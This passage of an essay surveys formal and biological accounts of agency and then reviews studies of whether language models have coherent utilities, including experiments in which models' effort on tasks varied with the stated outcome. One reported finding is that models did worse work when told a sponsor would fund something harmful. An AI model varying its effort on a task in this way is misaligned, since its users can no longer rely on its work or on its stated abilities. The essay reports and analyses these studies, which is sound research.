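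A difference of one multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 were enough, but it favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1 because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident.

In another trial, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When an agent could have only one goal, the device hypothesis scored much better, with 64.5 against 92.1 for the agent hypothesis (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent hypothesis's score improved to 30.3. A defender of utility theory can similarly let a shopper's tastes change, but in this test each change of goal lowers the probability of the path, so an agent that changed its goal at every step would score badly.

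A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because a wish to reach the ground does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally long and predict the same behaviour.

*E. coli* is also a borderline case. It swims in runs of about a second, then tumbles, which turns it in a roughly random direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked individual cells in 1972 and found that runs towards an attractive chemical lasted longer than usual, while runs away from it were about as long as when there was no chemical gradient. The rule "tumble less often when things are improving" predicts this. If we instead say that the cell wants the chemical, we might expect it to cut short its runs in the wrong direction too. But both descriptions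 give the same prediction of where most of a thousand cells will be in ten minutes.

The calculation compares only the hypotheses the investigator supplies, so the object running in circles might have counted as an agent if "complete as many laps as possible" had been on the list of goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two other objections. When a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is already so simple that no goal could describe it more briefly. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it might count a rock that happens to plug a pipe as an agent trying to stop the water.

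### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not adjust if someone widened the pipe, and the blue-minimising robot would keep firing even if its shots no longer removed anything blue.

Their own example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it aims right, and 0.3 if it aims left.

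Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. Aiming left now gives it the cheese with probability 0.7. A mouse that has only learned to run right will keep doing so, but one that runs to get cheese will start aiming left after enough trials. We can also test whether the mouse values being in the right-hand square for its own sake, by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it valued being in that square only as a means of getting cheese.

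A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will respond to a cold room by making it colder. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

An individual bacterium would probably fail for the same reason. Suppose a geneticist swaps the connections to its motor so that the cell tumbles more when conditions improve. The cell would then tend to drift away from sugar, and nothing we know about its steering suggests that it would detect the change and reverse it. Its descendants might recover through mutation and selection, much as Ibarra's bacteria became better at growing on glycerol. On this definition, the cell together with the evolutionary process that shaped it is a better candidate for an agent than the cell alone.

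The result depends on where the investigator draws the line between following a rule and changing it. An engineer could add an instruction that reverses the thermostat's output whenever that output makes a cold room colder. The new thermostat would adapt to the cooler and pass the test. But because the instruction was already built in, we could equally say that the thermostat is following one longer rule. A falling ball is easier to classify, because it would keep falling whatever the consequences.

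### Measuring goal-directedness

Both of these approaches sort systems into two classes, though the first attaches a probability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a sliding scale. They imagine agents that pursue a given goal with every degree of reliability and otherwise act as randomly as possible. The score measures how much better the best-fitting imaginary agent predicts a system's behaviour than pure chance does:

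score = max over β of the average of ln p(β) − ln(1/n)

Here p(β) is the probability that an agent with reliability β would take the action the system took, and n is the number of actions available.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For chance it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores zero, as does any system that can't affect the outcome.

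A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The thermostat scores 0.69 per decision if it always heats a cold room and never a warm one. If someone then replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat makes the room worse every time but still scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance would fix this.

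A bacterium would score low on each decision, but the scores would add up. If it made the better choice between swimming on and tumbling 60 per cent of the time, it would score only 0.02 per decision, but 20 over 1,000 decisions, which means odds of almost 500 million to 1 against pure chance. However, the score compares the bacterium with chance, not with a mechanical rule. Orseau's device would also predict the bacterium far better than chance, so a high total does not show that the intentional stance is worth taking.

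The investigator also has to choose what counts as a decision and as an outcome. If we describe a falling ball as choosing between up and down, it gets a perfect score for the goal of being lower. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way also gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. They avoid the second problem by leaving actions out of the goal and counting only their effects.

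With that restriction, the measure can reveal something about goals. In one experiment, a program moved through a grid towards a target, and MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to several. The program's score for reaching the target fell because success was less surprising. But when they searched for the goal that best fit the program's movements, the score for that goal stayed high, because the program always headed for the nearest target squares and behaved as if only those mattered.

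### Reading beliefs into a mechanism

Wentworth also wanted to know what a bacterium believes about its surroundings. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) works out what it would mean to interpret a system's physical states as beliefs. An observer assigns a belief to each state. When an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes's rule gives.

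A counter that goes up by one each time a coin lands heads and down by one each time it lands tails can satisfy this condition. We can read it as a reasoner who thinks the coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the first possibility by 3, so a count of 2 means odds of 9 to 1, and another head makes them 27 to 1. If the counter jams at 5, this reading no longer fits, because the next head should triple the odds but the count does not change.

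But the working counter has many other consistent readings, and nothing in the counter makes one of them correct. It could be read as a reasoner who thinks the coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, so each head multiplies the odds by 1.5. Even the jammed counter could be read as a reasoner who is convinced the tosses carry no information.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds goals and actions to this approach. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the chooser has incomplete information about its situation. The paper proposes checking whether a system's dynamics are consistent with acting optimally on the beliefs we have assigned to it, rather than asking which stance predicts better.

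McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system can be consistently interpreted as having goals and beliefs. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, at least one such interpretation makes that behaviour the only optimal one, as with Shah's twitching robot. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour.

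They also found that an agent's goal affects which beliefs we should assign to it. Suppose an agent needs to succeed at least once in two attempts and can't tell whether its first attempt worked. The first attempt works 90 per cent of the time. If it worked, action A would succeed on the second attempt, and if it failed, action B would. The agent should choose B, because A would work only if the agent had already succeeded. An observer who saw only the second choice might conclude that the agent was sure its first attempt had failed, although it had probably worked.

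A thermostat's states are easy to interpret as beliefs about the temperature. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat checks the temperature once a minute and switches the heater off at 24°C and on at 20°C. If the room is at 20°C at the first check, then just after every check it is at 20, 21, 22 or 23°C if the heater is on, and at 21, 22, 23 or 24°C if it is off. We can therefore interpret the "on" state as a belief that the temperature is between 20 and 23°C, and the "off" state as a belief that it is between 21 and 24°C. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that whenever a system keeps conditions within some desired range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently and that imply its goal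 is being met.

The theorem also covers a doorstop. It has only one state, so its belief about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs depend on the clues. By this standard *E. coli* is closer to the detective. Chemical marks on its receptors record how much sugar the bacterium met over the last few seconds, and whether it tumbles depends on the difference between that record and what it detects now. A falling ball's speed also carries information, since a ball moving at 4.4 metres per second has fallen about a metre from rest, but the ball doesn't use its speed to choose between actions.

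Wentworth expected less ambiguity than this, because some levels of description are self-contained. Engineers can predict the average density and momentum of a small region of water from the same averages in neighbouring regions, without tracking any molecules. If a model that included only a bacterium's goal and its record of recent sugar levels could predict its own future values in the same way, that would be a reason to prefer it to the countless other consistent readings.

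### A dispute in biology

Biologists also argue about agency, usually with less mathematics. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, attributes goals and problem-solving to cells and tissues as well as whole animals. In the 2025 paper *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin treat such attributions as claims about which methods of interacting with a system will work. Like Dennett, they think different observers can usefully describe the same system in different ways. They say that, to be justified, a description has to lead to new discoveries and experimental abilities, and that it should do this better than conventional descriptions.

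Chis-Ciure and Levin's examples include planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In 2017 Fallon Durant and colleagues, working with Levin, briefly blocked the channels that connect the cells in such fragments. About a quarter of the fragments grew into worms with two heads. The others looked normal, but when the researchers cut them again in plain water, about a quarter of the new fragments grew two heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the worm's pattern of electrical voltages as a stored representation of the correct body, which guides regrowth and can differ from the worm's current body.

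In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne find no empirical evidence that the agency perspective can advance experimental research. They also call it theoretically unsound for proponents to claim that neither mechanisms in the body nor natural selection can explain agency. DiFrisco and Gawne think complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

The flatworm experiment doesn't settle this, because a biologist who never spoke of goals could have done it. A lasting pattern of voltages that controls growth is a feedback mechanism, and the researchers changed it by blocking channels between cells. Levin can reply that thinking about stored goals led his group to try this, which may be true, but that is a claim about how scientists come up with ideas. To test it, two groups could start from the same data, one using concepts of agency and the other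 not, and each could publish its proposed interventions before anyone tried them. If the first group's proposals succeeded more often, that would be the evidence DiFrisco and Gawne say is missing.

Chis-Ciure and Levin also propose a score for any organism, which is the base-10 logarithm of the resources random search would use to reach a goal divided by the resources the organism uses. Using assumptions meant to underestimate the organisms' intelligence, they estimate that an amoeba following a chemical trail is about 200 times as efficient as random search, a score of 2.3. Planarians, which lose their heads in water containing barium and then grow new ones that tolerate it, score about 21, mostly because there are so many possibilities that random search does very badly.

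We can apply the same ratio to a falling ball by counting steps. The ball falls a metre in 1,000 steps of a millimetre. An object that moved up or down at random, with a ceiling at the starting height, would need a million steps on average, so the ball scores 3, higher than the amoeba. The ratio measures how direct a route is but doesn't explain why the system took it. Chis-Ciure and Levin also use William James's idea that intelligence is the ability to reach the same goal by different means when circumstances change. This excludes the ball, which will stay on a shelf if it lands on one.

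*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* agrees with the sceptics that if natural selection has already determined how an organism will respond to each situation, the organism is no more the source of its behaviour than a robot lawnmower is. The paper therefore reserves agency for cases in which the organism has to weigh several goals and selection has left the choice open. It argues that no set of instructions could cover such cases, because decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve all of them. But this result only rules out a program that finds the best policy in every such problem. An organism could still follow a simple program that works fairly well, as *E. coli* seems to do when it steers.

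Another approach is to ask what each description is useful for. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how different fields describe a slime mould that finds the shortest way through a maze. A control theorist needs only equations for the flow between neighbouring tubes. A cognitive scientist would deny that it is an agent and expect it not to learn from experience, while a developmental biologist would expect it to adapt to new disturbances. Hallgren treats these as different ways of compressing the same behaviour.

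They don't all predict the same thing, though, so we can still use experiments to decide between some of them. In 2016 Romain Boisseau and colleagues made slime moulds cross a bridge coated with quinine or caffeine to reach food. They hesitated at first but learned to ignore the substance over several days. This counts against the prediction that slime moulds can't learn. The result doesn't favour agency over mechanism, because a later experiment with salt suggested that slime moulds absorb the substance and that the absorbed substance works as their memory.

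### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a principle that, like expected utility, is meant to cover brains, bacteria and much else. Free energy here is a quantity from statistics and not the chemical kind:

F = Σ q(h) · ln[ q(h) / p(h, s) ]

In this formula, s is what a system senses, h runs over the possible hidden causes, q(h) is the probability that the system's state assigns to each cause, and p(h, s) is the probability that the system's model assigns to the cause and the sensation together. Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that a sensor reads "wet" 90 per cent of the time in rain and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. After a "wet" reading, a system that still gives rain a probability of 0.5 has a free energy of 1.20. Changing that probability to 0.9, as Bayes's rule requires, lowers the free energy to 0.69, its lowest possible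 value.

According to the free energy principle, roughly, anything that persists and remains distinct from its surroundings will look as if it is keeping its free energy low. Friston and others have applied the principle to nonliving physical systems. McGregor and colleagues note that researchers working on it usually look for a single privileged set of beliefs, related to the system's actual environment, whereas their own framework allows every consistent set. Virgo's work on regulators came partly from an attempt to remove the technical assumptions behind one version of the principle.

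In a 2018 interview, Friston said that the free energy principle can't be falsified, and compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. In his view, researchers can instead test process theories, which describe how a particular system carries out the principle. This is similar to Yudkowsky's position on expected utility, but Friston is more explicit about which part can be refuted.

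In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and two colleagues reported such a test using rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. They stimulated the neurons through 32 electrodes. The signals from half of these mostly followed one hidden source, and the signals from the other half mostly followed a second. With repeated stimulation, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second. The researchers fitted a simple network model to data from the early sessions and used it to predict how the connections between neurons would change later. The predictions agreed well with the later data. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted their ability to separate the sources, which the researchers interpreted as a change in the network's prior beliefs.

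The experiment could have refuted the process theory, since the connections might have changed in some other way or the drugs might have made no difference. But it could not have refuted the free-energy principle, because a failure would only have shown that these neurons carry out the principle differently from the model. It also couldn't show that the neurons have beliefs in any sense beyond their mechanism. Isomura and colleagues had already proved that the equations of their network, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connections, are mathematically the same as equations for reducing free energy. Someone who thought only about connections and firing rates would therefore have made the same predictions.

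Describing the cultures in terms of beliefs might still suggest an experiment that describing them in terms of connections would not. In the model, a neuron's excitability corresponds to the prior probability that a source is active. Researchers could train some cultures with a source that is active 50% of the time and others with one active 90% of the time. If the neurons' excitability settled at the values those frequencies imply, interpreting it as a prior belief would have predicted something that the drug experiment did not settle.

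## Trained AI models as a test of the theory

Yudkowsky made one advance prediction in his 2021 chat with Ngo, and it was about artificial neural networks. He said that if engineers train a large network until it starts solving many new problems, it will tend to put weights on aspects of outcomes and on possible futures. He predicted that it would then multiply the two kinds of weight, "by default, usually, roughly", to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

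Language models are a reasonable place to check this. They learn by predicting text and then from feedback on their answers, and they can now solve many problems that their makers never showed them. Researchers can measure four parts of the prediction separately:

| Part of the prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes have weights | Whether one set of utilities predicts new choices | Many circular preferences, or utilities that change with irrelevant wording |
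| Possible futures have weights | Whether choices respond to how likely each outcome is | Choices that ignore the odds |
| The model multiplies the weights | Whether a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes | A simpler rule that fits better |
| The products direct resources | Whether more effort goes to plans with larger products | Effort that doesn't depend on them |

All four should also hold better in models that solve more problems. Because the prediction includes the word "roughly", a few exceptions would not refute it. Yudkowsky did not specify how many would, so anyone testing it has to set that number beforehand.

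### Choosing between outcomes

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between goods. It came closer to satisfying GARP than human subjects did, though its consistency depended on how they worded the choices. But a program that always splits its money equally would also satisfy GARP, as would a worm that ignores its food. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes later results as still sensitive to the prompt, the model and its version. It also raises the problem that such tests treat the prompt as the budget and the model's text as the basket of goods. Because a model can play many characters, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends keeping it in one role throughout a test.

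Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did without budgets. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then looked for utilities that fit the answers. Their formula allows for some randomness:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

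μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance in that utility from one question to the next, and Φ is the bell-curve proportion from the energy-budget rule. If the kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved steadily with model size. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent that random choices would produce. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Many of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so a rule of preferring larger numbers would have predicted a good share of these choices. But the utilities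 also predicted 92.1 per cent of choices between policy proposals, which involved no such counts.

This is fairly good support for the first part of the prediction. Choices among investments gave a similar result in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), where transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. However, those models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as did the worms that changed their preference when a third smell was present.

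Wording and order can also affect a model's choices. Mazeika's group asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picks the first option would appear indifferent. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and new labels for the options, and even after long stretches of unrelated programming text. But a list that runs from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth can produce a high correlation even if many close decisions change.

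Moral dilemmas involve closer decisions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of dilemmas each, varying the severity of the stakes and the order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's choices in 36 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with choices that fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and no model's choices did so in all 12.

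### When one option gets better

A utility function should also apply to outcomes it was not fitted to. Suppose a model prefers modest flood defences to a new museum, and strong flood defences to modest ones. It should then prefer strong defences to the museum. If it prefers the museum instead, its preferences form a circle like Ann's.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of a statement from the *Utility Engineering* list, ordered from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times. Each pairing of a ladder with an unrelated statement was a test, which a model passed if no step up the ladder made it less likely to choose the ladder's version. Given two versions from the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. But across 16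 model configurations, they passed only 59.5 per cent of the tests against unrelated statements. Claude Opus 4.6 with step-by-step reasoning switched on scored highest, at 80.1 per cent.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
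| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models but lowered the score of another, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues note that companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

The pass rate is both too strict and too lenient. If two neighbouring versions are equally attractive and each answer is a coin toss, the higher version will do worse about 44 per cent of the time, so a model can fail by chance. A model that always rejects a statement, however good the version, passes automatically. This may explain part of Opus 4.6's high score, since with reasoning on, its choices showed a statistically clear trend up the ladder in only 58 per cent of comparisons. The models' choices did mostly move in the right direction, and a smooth rising curve accounted for 93 per cent of the variation on average,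 which supports rough weights but not a complete and stable ranking.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a subtler test. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. If it has a single ranking and the same amount of random error for every outcome, it must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. For every model and dataset in the study, the choices violated this condition more than chance would explain. The paper's alternative is that a model draws on several rankings at once.

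But a violation of the condition doesn't rule out every model with one ranking. The formula in *Utility Engineering* lets some utilities vary more than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 0.2, 0 and −0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1 for A and B and 1 for C. The formula then predicts that A is chosen over B 92 per cent of the time, B over C 54 per cent, and A over C only 62 per cent. To decide between this explanation and one with several rankings, researchers would have to compare how well each predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

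### Do models multiply?

Mazeika and colleagues used gambles to test the parts of the theory about probability and multiplication. They measured a model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the odds itself. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for victories by the individual candidates. For gambles without stated odds, the gap between the two utilities had a correlation of −0.68 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

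Yudkowsky predicted a shrinking discrepancy, but other rules could produce one too. A model that places every gamble somewhere between its best and worst outcomes will often be close to the average. A better test would use gambles on which the rules disagree. For example, one plan might have a 10 per cent chance of an outcome with a utility of 1.0, and another a 50 per cent chance of an outcome with a utility of 0.4. A model that multiplies utility by probability gets 0.1 and 0.2, and chooses the second plan. A model that adds them gets 1.1 and 0.9, and chooses the first.

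Another of their experiments had a better control. It used 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations could each lead to a good or a bad ending. If a model values the good ending at 1 and the bad one at 0, it should value a situation with a 70 per cent chance of the good ending at 0.7, and one with a 20 per cent chance at 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, the models' values no longer fit the pattern. The method could therefore have detected a failure, and the result is some evidence that models value some situations for what they lead to.

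### From answers to effort

Yudkowsky's prediction was about how a network divides its resources, and a model could answer questions about outcomes consistently without using those answers for anything else. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards testing whether models use them by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. These are still stated choices, since no painting was at risk and the model gave up nothing by naming one.

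Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the models' preferences affected their work. They asked models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese, and told them that if their entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models then judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was tied to which entry.

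Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. The result did not change when the difference in utility was larger or when the models reasoned before writing the essays. The models could have done better work, because entries written with a plea for effort in the prompt won 76.8 per cent of the time. Entries written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 per cent. Entries written for a sponsor who was going to fund something harmful won only 40.5 per cent against entries written with no sponsor.

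This is the strongest evidence against the last part of the prediction. A defender could say that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, which would make the outcomes irrelevant to their expected utility. But the harmful outcomes were just as fictional and did affect the work, possibly because training had taught the models to avoid helping with harm. The defender could also say that the models really value following instructions, which would explain why the plea for effort worked. That may be true, but this explanation gives up the utilities that fitted the models' choices so well, and the new ones would need their own test.

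Preferences may have more influence on other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues found models' preferences reflected in their advice about donations and in which requests they refused, but found mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Neither experiment required a model to divide something scarce between competing plans. Researchers could test this by giving a model 100 attempts to divide between two programming projects, each with its own reward and chance of success. They would measure the model's utilities for the rewards separately, then change the odds and see whether it moved attempts from one project to the other.

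### Hot messes

A different line of research asks whether models fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts at the same task. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, and one that failed in a different way each time would have high variance.

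The researchers had models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, attempt science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Difficulty alone didn't explain this. When the researchers split the attempts at each programming task by the median number of actions, the two groups scored about the same, but the longer attempts were much less consistent.

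In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Critics replied online that the paper overstates its case, and a flaw in its measure partly supports them. Suppose a model's code passes an automatic check in 20 per cent of attempts, and each failure counts as an error of 1. The total error is 0.8, of which 0.64 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.8, or 0.2. If the model improves to a 90 per cent pass rate, the total error falls to 0.1, with 0.01 from squared bias and 0.09 from variance. Error-incoherence rises to 0.9, even though the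 model is now more accurate and more consistent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors and still score as more incoherent.

The critics also distinguished how well a system's parts work together from how much the system can accomplish over many steps. One pointed out that Google is less well integrated than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable. A system can be wasteful and still achieve its goals, so high variance would not show that an AI is harmless.

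It would not refute Yudkowsky's prediction either. A model that values two plans equally may choose a different one each time, and a model with no variance may just be repeating a mistake. The measure also covers one task at a time, so it can't show whether a model pursues the same goal across tasks. For example, a model might reliably write good speeches for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next, and these would not reveal a preference about the tax.

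Another of the paper's experiments comes closer to testing the prediction. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to copy the steps of a program that moves downhill to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As network size increased, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that size helped the networks learn where to go more than it helped them stay on course. But these networks were trained only to copy individual steps, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction was about networks trained until they solve problems. That kind of training would penalise a network for wandering off course.

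### Preferences learned from people

The largest difficulty with all these tests is that language models learn from human writing. People write that they would rather have $500,000 than $10, and that poverty is bad. They also write textbooks on how to calculate expected utility. A model that had only learned to continue such text plausibly would rank many outcomes consistently, and a larger one would probably do so more consistently. Language models are therefore not an independent domain for testing a theory developed to describe human choices.

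Several findings fit this rival account at least as well as they fit Yudkowsky's. For example, models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, though utility theory doesn't require different choosers to want the same things. Mazeika and colleagues think the utilities probably converge because the models train on much of the same text.

The models also discount delayed rewards roughly as people do. Suppose someone divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1n if it arrives in n months. Offered $1,000 now or $1,080 next month, he takes the $1,000, because the later payment is worth only $982 to him now. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $455 and $470, so he plans to wait for the larger one. After a year he will change his mind, and a dealer who knows this can charge him for switching. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic discounting curve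 like this one, and the curve generally fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Each choice alone is compatible with a utility function, but a model that kept applying the curve as time passed would be open to a money pump. Copying people explains the curve more naturally than pressure towards coherence does.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models also reproduce human disagreements. With reasoning on, the models passed 89 per cent of comparisons for ladders about life and species, but only 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom, where people disagree more. This difference may partly be an artefact of the pass rate, since a ladder about saving lives passes automatically if every version of its statement beats nearly any alternative.

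Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models do more than repeat what they have read, partly because a simple formula could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and did so better for larger models. But a model that only predicted which outcome a typical writer would prefer would also need some internal record of how attractive each outcome is. The finding shows that the model contains this information, but not that the information affects anything beyond its answers. Researchers could check for a wider effect by altering the internal activity and seeing whether the model then worked harder for different outcomes.

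They could also remove some of the human influence by inventing goods. Suppose a model has to complete a long series of programming tasks and can earn tokens called daxes and wugs. A dax buys another attempt and a wug buys a hint, but the model can learn this only by using them. Nobody has written about how many daxes a wug is worth, so copying human preferences would not give the model a consistent exchange rate. If it developed one, adjusted it when hints became less reliable, and spent its attempts accordingly, that would support all four parts of the prediction. The model might still be applying arithmetic from an economics textbook, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a model trained on text without economics or decision theory.
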